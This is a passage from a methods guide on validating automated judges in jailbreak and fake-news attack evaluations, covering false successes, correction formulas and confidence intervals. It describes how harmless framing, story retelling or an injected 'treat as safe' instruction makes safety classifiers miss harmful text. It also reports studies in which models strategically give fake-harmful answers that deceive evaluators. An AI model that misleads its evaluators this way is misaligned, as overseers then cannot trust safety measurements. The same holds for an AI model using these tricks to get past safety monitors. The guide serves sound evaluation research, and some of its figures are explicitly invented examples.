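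5. Repeat this several hundred times. The surrogate passes if the mixed labels stay above the limit in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The researchers simulated labellers with known error rates. With 100 items, surrogates passed the check 88% of the time when they were more accurate than the labellers, and less than 5% of the time when they were less accurate. With 200 items, the more accurate surrogates passed 98% of the time.

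They then tried 18 language models on 20 real data sets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, and in 95 when each model used its best type of prompt. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five types of prompt makes a pass by chance more likely.

The test worked well on one data set of small photographs, for which the correct answers are known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

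The allowance grows as people disagree more, so the test is unreliable when they hardly agree. In the simulations, a surrogate that answered at random could pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test unless alpha is at least 0.2.

A model can also pass overall and still agree poorly with some groups of people. On a set of conversations labelled for safety, four models passed when the researchers drew labels from everyone, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx labellers.

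### What a pass leaves open about attacked inputs

The result of either test holds only for the kind of items in the sample. A surrogate that passes on unmodified articles may still fail on reworded ones, and adding a few reworded articles to the sample doesn't solve this. Suppose three experts label 90 unmodified and 10 reworded articles and agree on all of them. The surrogate matches the experts on every unmodified article and is wrong on every reworded one. Each expert's score is then 0.10 higher than the surrogate's, which is within the allowance of 0.2 for experts, so the surrogate still passes the original test against all three.

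The newer test would reject this surrogate because the test's allowance is zero when people agree perfectly. But the test averages over all the items, so if people agreed less, it could miss a failure confined to a few items.

Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately. In the fake-news case, the originals, the synonym swaps and the full rewrites count as three domains. Three labellers and three domains make nine comparisons, and the correction for multiple tests has to cover all of them. If the surrogate passes on full rewrites, the result applies only to that way of rewriting, so a new attack needs a new sample.

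Neither test can detect mistakes that people and the surrogate share, and an attack can cause such mistakes. The 80 responses in Gao's audit contained harmful text with harmless wording added around it, which had led automated judges to label them harmless. In two of the five cases where the human labellers disagreed, an opening sentence of refusal had also misled one labeller. If the same attack misleads most labellers, the majority vote is wrong and the surrogate is marked correct for agreeing with it. Researchers can detect this by including some attacked items whose correct label is known from how they were made, such as an article from which someone has removed the false claim.

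## Testing the surrogate under attack

A surrogate can agree closely with people on a random sample of reworded articles and still do badly in the evaluation. The evaluation depends on the surrogate's accuracy on the rewordings that count as successful attacks, where errors can be far more common than in a random sample.

At the error rates estimated for the label check in the last section, 1,000 full rewrites of fake articles would include 800 that keep the false claim and 200 that lose it. The surrogate would accept 760 of those that keep the claim and 40 of those that lose it, so only 5% of the accepted rewrites would be bad. Suppose the stand-in detector labels 10% of the rewrites that keep the claim "real", and 90% of those that lose it, because an article without the false claim is no longer fake. The evaluation would then count 76 + 36 = 112 successful attacks, of which 36 (32%) would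 be false successes. The surrogate is as accurate as before, but bad rewrites make up a larger share of the successes than of the accepted rewrites because the detector labels them "real" much more often than good ones.

An attack can make this worse if the attacker makes many attempts and counts any positive verdict, tunes the attack on the judge's score, or produces text that misleads the judge.

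### Many attempts, and any positive counts

Suppose that a judge wrongly reports success on a share f of harmless responses, and that its errors are independent, so that an error on one response makes an error on the next no more likely. The chance of at least one false success in K harmless attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K.

With f = 1% and K = 100, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A judge that correctly classifies 99% of harmless responses would therefore make the attack appear to succeed on most requests, even if it never worked. To keep the chance below 5%, f would have to be about 0.05%, and confirming that rate would take about 6,000 harmless responses without a single error.

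Errors are rarely independent, because responses to the same request resemble each other. Suppose the judge is wrong about half of the responses to 2 of every 100 requests, and never wrong about responses to the other 98. Its average error rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts only 2% of requests have a false success. An error rate measured on single responses therefore can't predict the number of false successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects among responses.

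They also tested the effect of repetition without an attack. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of their three judges found any successes. With 100 responses per request, a search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a fine-tuned classifier counted 80%, and the language model Qwen3-30B counted 50%. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%.

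If the manual figure is roughly right, most of the successes flagged by Qwen3-30B were real, while more than half of those flagged by the phrase search were false. Some of the false ones were incoherent text that contained no refusal. Repetition can therefore expose weaknesses in both the victim model and the judge. Running the unmodified requests with the same number of attempts as the attack shows how much of the reported success comes from repetition alone.

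*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to the characters of a request, collects up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. In the paper's opening example, best-of-N has the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks compared. After the researchers multiply each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, best-of-N has the lowest.

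This result is more reliable than the same study's near-chance accuracy figures, because precision depends only on the responses a judge flagged, and those are the ones people rated. The adjustment is still rough. It ignores real successes that the judge missed, and it applies the precision of single responses to a rate for whole requests. If the judge flags several responses to one request, the chance that at least one is a real success is higher than the precision, so the adjusted rate may be too low.

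The researchers advise collecting several positives for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of positives are real and the errors are independent, one positive has a 30% chance of being a real success, and five have an 83% chance of including at least one. But a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may misclassify the other four in the same way, so the extra positives are most useful if people read them.

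*The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual rule with a stricter one that counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. The stricter rule would remove most isolated false positives, but it measures how reliably an attack works, and many attackers need only one success.

### An attack tuned on the judge's score

Some attacks use the judge during the search. A program tries a change, reads the judge's score, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. The score can rise because the response has become more harmful or because the judge has made a mistake, and the program keeps the change either way. The formula above no longer applies, because the search moves towards responses that the judge gets wrong.

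*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as attacks were optimised. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so the flat ratings don't show that the attacks were exploiting the judge. StrongREJECT's preselection of the responses had also left out most refusals at every stage. The researchers' explanation is that optimisation mainly stops the victim model from refusing and doesn't make its answers more harmful.

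Gao provides clearer evidence that a search can find a judge's errors. Gao's search used the open weights of HarmBench's specialised classifier to make it miss 21 of 30 harmful responses that it had flagged with high confidence.

A held-out judge, one that the attack never used, can reveal whether the attack exploited errors peculiar to the original judge. If it did, its success rate should fall when the held-out judge scores the same responses. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports such a test for an attack tuned on StrongREJECT. When the HarmBench classifier rescored the results, the attack kept its advantage over a comparison method on most victim models.

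That makes errors peculiar to StrongREJECT a less likely explanation, but the two judges may share other errors, since judges tend to mislabel the same responses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges, most of them running on the same language model, and found that they differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. The instructions and scoring method evidently matter as well as the model, so the held-out judge should differ from the other judge in all three to make shared errors less likely.

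A model used for both the search and the final scoring doesn't always give a higher success rate than a separate judge. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B guided an attack called PAIR and also judged the results. It counted 21% of PAIR's cases as successes, while the fine-tuned classifier counted 46%. But the two judges may use different criteria for success, so Qwen3-30B's role in the search could still have raised its figure.

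### Text that misleads the judge

Gao tested whether harmless wording around a harmful response could change a judge's verdict. Gao left the harmful text unchanged and added one of four kinds of framing, such as a sentence of refusal at the start. The test used only responses that people considered harmful and that the judge had already flagged.

| Judge | Responses tested | Missed after a refusal sentence | Missed under at least one framing |
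|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | about 263 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 38.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 87.5% | 100% |

The samples for the two Qwen models are small because these judges had caught few harmful responses to begin with. Qwen2.5-3B missed all 16 responses in its sample, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 79% to 100%. Even so, the gap between the general models and the specialised classifier is too large to be due to chance.

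Gao's human audit covered a sample of 80 responses whose verdicts had changed. All 80 still counted as harmful after a review of the disagreements, so these changed verdicts were the judges' mistakes, as expected from the test's design.

Gao recommends specialised classifiers partly because of this result, but other specialised classifiers have done much worse. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four of them on 100 responses, half harmful and half safe. In one test, a language model retold each response as a story. In another, the researchers put harmless text before and after each response. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each classifier missed.

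| Judge | Original | Retold as a story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, at 93%, but it missed every harmful response once the researchers added harmless text. Accuracy on the original responses is therefore a poor guide to robustness. The HarmBench classifier resisted that change but had the largest increase in misses, 24 points, when the researchers rewrote the responses as stories. It also missed 94% of harmful responses when they added a much longer harmless passage at the end.

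The story versions were no harder for people to label, since new human labels matched the originals completely. Each judge was tested on only 50 harmful responses, so a single response changes its score by two percentage points, but chance can't explain WildGuard's large drop.

Eiras and colleagues also tested a general-purpose judge, Selene Mini, by adding to each response an instruction to treat it as safe. Accuracy fell from 89% to 10%, which they present as a successful attack. But the judge labelled 90% of the harmful responses safe and 90% of the safe ones harmful, so the instruction may have caused it to mix up which answer meant "harmful". An evaluator who measured only missed harm would not have noticed the errors on safe responses.

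The judge's prompt can matter as much as the model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built RobustJudge, a program that tests judges of answer quality with 15 attacks and eight defences. In one test, the judge chose between a good translation and a poor one to which the attacker had added misleading text. With a plain prompt, Mistral-7B failed to choose the good translation 37.5% of the time. With a more detailed prompt that asked it to write its own answer first, it failed 96.3% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B failed 6.7% of the time with the plain prompt and never with the detailed one. A prompt that protects one model may therefore make another easier to attack, so a judge needs to be tested again whenever its prompt changes.

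When scoring single answers, newer and stronger judge models were not consistently harder to attack. The average attack success rate was 82.8% against GPT-5 and 92.1% against gpt-oss-120b. These rates make the attacks look more effective than they were, because the study counted a success whenever the judge's score rose relative to an automatic measure of the answer's quality. A tiny rise was enough, and so was an unchanged score if the added text lowered the quality measure. GPT-5's scores usually moved only slightly.

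None of the eight defences did well on every measure. Splitting the text into different tokens before the judge reads it stopped the most attacks, but the judge kept only 30% of its normal performance. Three simple changes to the prompt, such as marking off the text to be judged, preserved over 92% of that performance but didn't make the attacks less successful. A judge with a warning in its prompt therefore still needs to be tested.

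The framing in Gao's study and most of the changes that Eiras and colleagues tested cause judges to miss harmful responses, which makes an attack look weaker than it is. Responses that sound harmful but aren't can make an attack look stronger than it is. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors or is otherwise harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-only judge the researchers tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations could detect the deception reliably, but an evaluator can't run them on a closed model that returns only text.

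Developers may even want this behaviour. *Training with Honeypots* trains models so that, when an attack gets past their safeguards, they tend to give answers that automated judges see as harmful but that are of little use. A model trained this way could be safer than another and still have a higher measured ASR.

Whether the judge is wrong about such an answer depends on what counts as success. The judge could be right under the labelling rule in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which doesn't depend on whether the instructions would work. If success means usable help, an expert in the subject has to check the content, because an ordinary reader may be fooled as easily as the judge.

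### A check that is safe to run

The researcher in the fake-news case can test the label check without producing any harmful text. The evaluation will allow 20 rewordings per article and count an article as a success if at least one gets past the detector and the surrogate labels it as keeping the false claim. The test uses separate articles and has four parts.

1. **Attack articles that can't yield a real success.** Someone takes 200 fake articles and removes the false claim from half of them. In the other half, they change it into a true statement, which is harder to notice. The researcher then runs the full attack on all 200, with 20 attempts each. Any success is false unless a rewording has put the claim back, so people read the ones that the surrogate accepts. This test covers the whole procedure and doesn't assume that errors are independent.
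2. **Add harmless framing.** The researcher takes 100 articles that contain the false claim and 100 that don't, all of which the surrogate has labelled correctly, and surrounds them with harmless text of several kinds and lengths. An article fails if any version changes the surrogate's label. The researcher also makes an equal number of trivial edits, such as an extra blank line, to see how many labels change by chance.
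3. **Bring in a held-out judge.** The researcher runs a small pilot of the real attack and draws 100 of its successes at random. A different model, which had no part in the attack, labels them. Its prompt also differs, asking it to quote the sentence that makes the claim before it answers.
4. **Have people read the same 100 successes.** They don't see either model's labels.

The researcher sets the pass limits in advance. The results here are invented.

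| Test | What counts as an error | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on 200 articles without the claim | The attack "succeeds" on the article | 3 | 70 |
| Framing around 100 articles with the claim | The label changes to "missing" | 4 | 3 |
| Framing around 100 articles without the claim | The label changes to "present" | 4 | 2 |
| Held-out judge on 100 pilot successes | It answers "missing" | 9 | 26 |
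| People on the same 100 successes | They answer "missing" | 4 | 30 |

With three errors in 200, the 95% interval for the error rate extends up to 4.3%, and with four in 100 it extends up to 9.9%. The limit for the held-out judge is looser because the judge also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 5% of good rewordings, it will rarely reject more than nine in 100.

The surrogate passed the earlier check against human labels and resists the framing, but it fails the other tests. In the earlier check, it had already missed 20% of the rewordings that had lost their claim. With 20 attempts per article, that miss rate was bound to produce many false successes. If the errors had been independent, nearly all of the 200 articles would have had at least one false success.

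Suppose that people found 30 bad rewordings, of which the held-out judge rejected 22 and accepted eight. Counting only rewordings that both judges accept would remove most of the false successes, but eight of the remaining 74 would still be bad. It is safest to use the surrogate to screen out obvious failures and have people check every success before it counts. If the researcher changes the surrogate's prompt instead, the new version needs to be tested on a fresh set of articles.

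To test a jailbreak judge, the researcher can reuse a public set of human-labelled responses and add only harmless wording, as Gao did. To check for false successes, the researcher can run the judge on batches of responses labelled harmless, each containing as many responses as the attack makes attempts. It is best to fill each batch with responses to the same request, because this preserves how the judge's errors cluster.

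A surrogate that passes a test has been shown to resist only the manipulations in that test. Li, Xu and colleagues tried ready-made attacks on one answer scored by a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud, and the scores hardly changed. When they adapted the attack to the service's scores and added irrelevant filler text, the scores varied widely, reaching about 8 out of 10 at one length although the answer still contained its errors. One example can't establish a failure rate, but an attacker who can keep querying the judge may find a weakness that a fixed set of tests misses.

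## Correcting the figures and reporting them

A surrogate that passes all these tests still makes some mistakes, which change the rates measured with it. A researcher who knows how often it makes each kind of mistake can use a formula to remove their average effect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect.

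### The correction formula

The correction starts from the formula given earlier for the rate that a judge reports on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate,

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

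The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would report even if no attack worked. The denominator is how much the reported rate rises as the true rate goes from 0 to 100%.

Gao's figures imply, for example, that the HarmBench judge caught 263 of about 270 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 0.974, and wrongly flagged 52 of about 326 harmless ones. Its specificity was therefore 274/326, or 0.84. If the same judge gives an ASR of 30% in a new evaluation, and its error rates are the same there, the true rate is (0.30 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.84 − 1), or about 17%.

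A judge's misses can distort a reported attack success rate (ASR) more than its false alarms do. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if its ASR is above 75% in at least one area of misuse. Suppose the judge used to measure ASR counted 2% of failed attacks as successes and missed 20% of successful ones. A reported 75% would then correspond to a true rate of about 94%, so the threshold would be much stricter than it looks.

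### Why multiplying by precision gives a different answer

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both recommend a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. In the example, that gives 0.30 × 0.835, or 25%, instead of 17%.

The difference arises because 45% of the responses in Gao's set were harmful, compared with 17% in the new evaluation. The judge therefore flags fewer harmful responses and more harmless ones, so its precision falls from 84% to about 56%. Multiplying 30% by 56% gives 16.8%, close to the true 17%. The error comes from applying a published precision to an evaluation with a different share of harmful responses. Gao recommends measuring precision on a labelled sample of the same data, which avoids it.

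Multiplying by precision, even the right one, counts only the successes that the judge found. To include the ones it missed, the researcher also has to divide by sensitivity. This changes the result little for the HarmBench judge, which misses 3% of harmful responses, but a great deal for Qwen2.5-7B. On Gao's set, that model flagged 50 of the 596 responses, or 8.4%. Multiplying by its precision of 0.94 gives 7.9%, although people had labelled 45% harmful. Gao acknowledges that the precision correction doesn't fix low sensitivity.

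### The confidence interval

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so a corrected rate is less certain than the raw one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Its squared standard error is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

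Here p is the reported rate among n responses and t is the corrected rate. The calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled, contains m₀ failures and m₁ successes. The term with n is the uncertainty from the evaluation, and the terms with m₀ and m₁ are the uncertainty from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each error-rate estimate, and they adjust the reported rate in a similar way. These adjustments make the interval more reliable for small samples.

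Suppose the HarmBench judge flagged 300 of 1,000 responses and Gao's 596 labels are the calibration set. The 95% interval for the true rate is 12% to 22%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact would give 14% to 21%, which is too narrow. Running the judge on millions more responses would still leave a margin of about 4 percentage points on either side, because the calibration set would stay the same size.

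The formula treats the 1,000 responses as independent. If several of them answer the same request, the researcher should instead use a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole requests, with all their responses, rather than single responses.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval stops at zero and has only an upper half. With the same judge and a reported rate of 50%, their formula requires nearly 900 labels.

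Correcting a judge may not be the best use of those labels. If people had labelled 596 of the new responses without any judge, the margin would be about 3 points instead of 5. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%, even with unlimited surrogate labels and a true rate of 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

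So the formula is most useful when calibration labels already exist. But such labels usually come from an earlier evaluation, where the judge's error rates may have been different.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. The HarmBench judge has a J of 0.81 on Gao's set. Qwen2.5-7B, with a sensitivity of 0.174 and a specificity of 0.991, has a J of 0.165.

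Dividing by 0.165 multiplies every difference by about six. An ASR of 5% measured with Qwen2.5-7B becomes 25% after correction, and 6% becomes 31%. With 1,000 responses, the corrected interval for a measured 5% is about 12% to 36%.

The correction can produce impossible rates. With these error rates, any reported rate below 0.9% gives a negative result, and any rate above 17.4% gives a result over 100%. Lee and colleagues set such results to 0 or 100%. A result far outside the range of 0 to 100% suggests that the judge's error rates in this evaluation differ from those in the calibration set.

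### Error rates from a different set of responses

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on which kinds of success and failure the set contains, but not on how common successes are. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses, from one attack on two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of them successful. The HarmBench judge missed 21 of these and wrongly flagged 6 others, so its sensitivity was 56% and its specificity 99%. On Gao's set, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 84%.

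Correcting this evaluation with Gao's error rates would make its result much less accurate. The judge's figure was 3.2% and the figure from human labels was 4.6%, but the formula gives −16% with Gao's error rates.

All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, so most of the failures here were easy to recognise, which probably explains the high specificity. Many of the misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Some of the gap may also come from the labelling, because the two studies defined harm differently and this one used a single labeller.

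The judge's errors also differed between the two victim models. It detected 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama-3. The last row of the table applies the correction formula with the same pair of error rates for both models.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench judge, as reported | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench judge, corrected with shared error rates | 6.9% | 2.4% |

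The human labels show no clear difference between the models, but the judge makes Llama-2 look more vulnerable, and the shared correction nearly doubles that gap. OpenAI's moderation tool makes Llama-3 look more vulnerable instead, at 7.7% compared with 3.5% for Llama-2. It flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labeller didn't count, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

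*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why sharing error rates has this effect. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the false-alarm term cancels and the formula divides the reported difference by J. If its error rates differ between the models, this division enlarges the resulting bias along with any real difference.

Fiedler tested this on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer.

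| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction gives a narrow interval that supports a false conclusion. Using separate error rates avoids that conclusion, but the interval becomes too wide to be useful because the judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers.

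Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share error rates. But an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On the maths questions, the interval included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

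The same problem arises when a researcher compares unmodified requests with attacked ones, because an attack can change how easy the responses are to judge. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% on responses to unmodified requests, but 90% and 85% on responses to attacked ones. If the true success rate is 5% without the attack and 20% with it, the judge labels 6.7% and 30% of responses as successes. Correcting both figures with the error rates for unmodified requests gives 5% and 30%, so the attack appears to add 25 percentage points. Correcting each figure with its own error rates gives 5% and 20%, the true difference of 15 points.

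Error rates should also be measured separately for each attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A search for refusal phrases gave it an ASR of 96%, while a language-model judge gave it 2.7%. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one victim model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, and its false-positive rate on other attacks wouldn't have revealed the problem.

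### Combining a few human labels with many surrogate labels

A researcher who can pay for new labels can have people label a random sample of the responses under evaluation. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the surrogate's rate on the unlabelled responses. It then subtracts the amount by which the surrogate's rate exceeded the human rate in the labelled sample.

Suppose an attack produces 2,000 responses. People label 200 of them and find 35 successes (17.5%). The surrogate labels 62 of the same 200 as successes (31%), and 32 of those labels are correct. Its rate is 13.5 points higher than the human rate. It also labels 540 of the other 1,800 responses as successes (30%). Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the 13.5 points from this 30%, which gives an estimated success rate of 16.5%.

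A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to the surrogate when its labels are less informative. For yes-or-no labels, its estimate is nearly the same as applying the sample's success rates for flagged and unflagged responses to the full set. In the sample, 32 of the 62 responses that the surrogate flagged were real successes, as were 3 of the 138 that it didn't flag. Applying those rates to all 602 flagged and 1,398 unflagged responses gives about 341 successes, or 17.1%.

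| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 17.5% | ±5.3 points |
| PPI | 16.5% | ±5.7 points |
| PPI++ | 17.1% | ±4.3 points |
| Correction formula | 16.1% | ±7.6 points |

In this example, the correction formula and plain PPI both give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, and its margin of error is about what 300 human labels alone would give. The surrogate's 1,800 extra labels therefore add about as much precision as 100 more human labels would.

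Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, and PPI is at least as precise as the correction formula. They tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with PPI and 76–96 with the correction formula. But the 41 to 49 human votes in the labelled sample alone would give intervals roughly 24–26 points wide. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and their labels seem to have added no precision.

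PPI and PPI++ require the labelled sample to be typical of the responses under evaluation. Lee and colleagues simulated a case in which the true rate was 50% in the evaluation but anywhere from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. PPI gave biased estimates whenever the two rates differed. The correction formula stayed accurate because it needs only the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. The simulation kept those error rates fixed, but in practice they can change considerably, as they did for the HarmBench judge.

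Using labels from another model in PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ adapted this way becomes the correction formula, with the same division by J. The safest choice for an attack evaluation is therefore to label a random sample from each attack and use PPI++. If only old labels exist, researchers can fall back on the correction formula, but they should still check a few new responses to see whether the old error rates hold.

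Even PPI++ can produce a misleading estimate. On the biology questions, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labelled questions, and Gemma probably did unusually well on those.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, constrained maximum likelihood, for researchers who can't determine a judge's error rates exactly but can set limits on how high they are.

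### Recognised items remain in the score

These methods correct labels that differ from people's labels, so none of them removes the inflation caused by items that a surrogate recognises. A surrogate detector that looks up or has memorised a fact-checker's verdict gives the right label, and its accuracy on unmodified inputs stays just as high after the correction. The researcher has to deal with recognition separately, for example by running the attack on articles published after the detector's release.

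The correction can also be distorted if the judge was trained on a public calibration set, because it may then classify that set more accurately than new responses. Suppose its sensitivity is 95% on both, but its specificity is 95% on the public set and 85% on new responses. A reported ASR of 30% should be corrected to 19%, but using the public set's specificity gives 28%. Calibration items therefore need the same contamination checks as test items.

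### What to report

Readers can't check a correction without knowing what the judge counted as a success. In a review of 76 papers on attacks against language models, Wan and colleagues found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The cutoff for success also affects the attack success rate. One judge scored their 1,040 responses from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% when only the top score did.

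The number of attempts can change which attack looks best. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on one model, an attack that rewords requests was 32 points ahead of one that wraps them in a science-fiction story. With a limit of five responses per request for both, the rewording attack was 50 points behind, although the researchers had also changed how it searched.

Precision and recall don't directly show how often a judge counts a failure as a success, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* also reports the false-positive rate. Fiedler recommends stating which sources of uncertainty each interval covers. Raw counts are worth including so that readers can apply a different correction.

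The table reports an invented final run of the fake-news evaluation. The detector labels 1,000 new articles and gets 650 right. After the attack rewords the articles, the evaluation counts 260 of those 650 as successful attacks. People read 100 of the 260 and confirm 80. They also read 100 of the other 390 and find 3 real successes that the label check had wrongly rejected. The estimated number of real successes is 0.80 × 260 + 0.03 × 390, or about 220, so the ASR is 34% instead of 40%.

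| | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Originals that the detector labels as the fact-checkers did, out of all originals | Labels that go from right to wrong when the rewording keeps the main claim, out of originals first labelled correctly |
| Raw counts | 650 of 1,000 (240 of 400 fake, 410 of 600 real) | 260 of 650 (132 of 240 fake, 128 of 410 real) |
| Access settings | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, exact files recorded, no search or other tools | Same detector and settings. The attacker sees only the final label and rewords each article once. |
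| Contamination checks | All articles are newer than the detector. Accuracy is 72% on matched older articles, and 60% with the article deleted from the prompt, the same as always answering "real". | Same articles, and the prompts differ only in the article. Uncorrected ASR is 30% on the older articles. |
| Who decides | Fact-checkers | Fact-checkers' verdicts, plus a label check by a different model, with its version, prompt and cutoff recorded |
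| Missing labels | 6, counted as errors | 9, counted as failed attacks |
| Human check | None beyond the fact-checkers' verdicts | 80 of 100 counted successes confirmed, and 3 successes found among 100 other articles |
| Judge's error rates | Not applicable | Sensitivity 95% (about 86–99%), specificity 88% (about 83–92%), measured on this attack |
| Uncorrected rate | 65% | 40% |
| Final rate and 95% interval | 65% (62–68%) | 34% (29–39%) |
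| What the interval covers | The choice of articles | The choice of articles and of the sample that people read |
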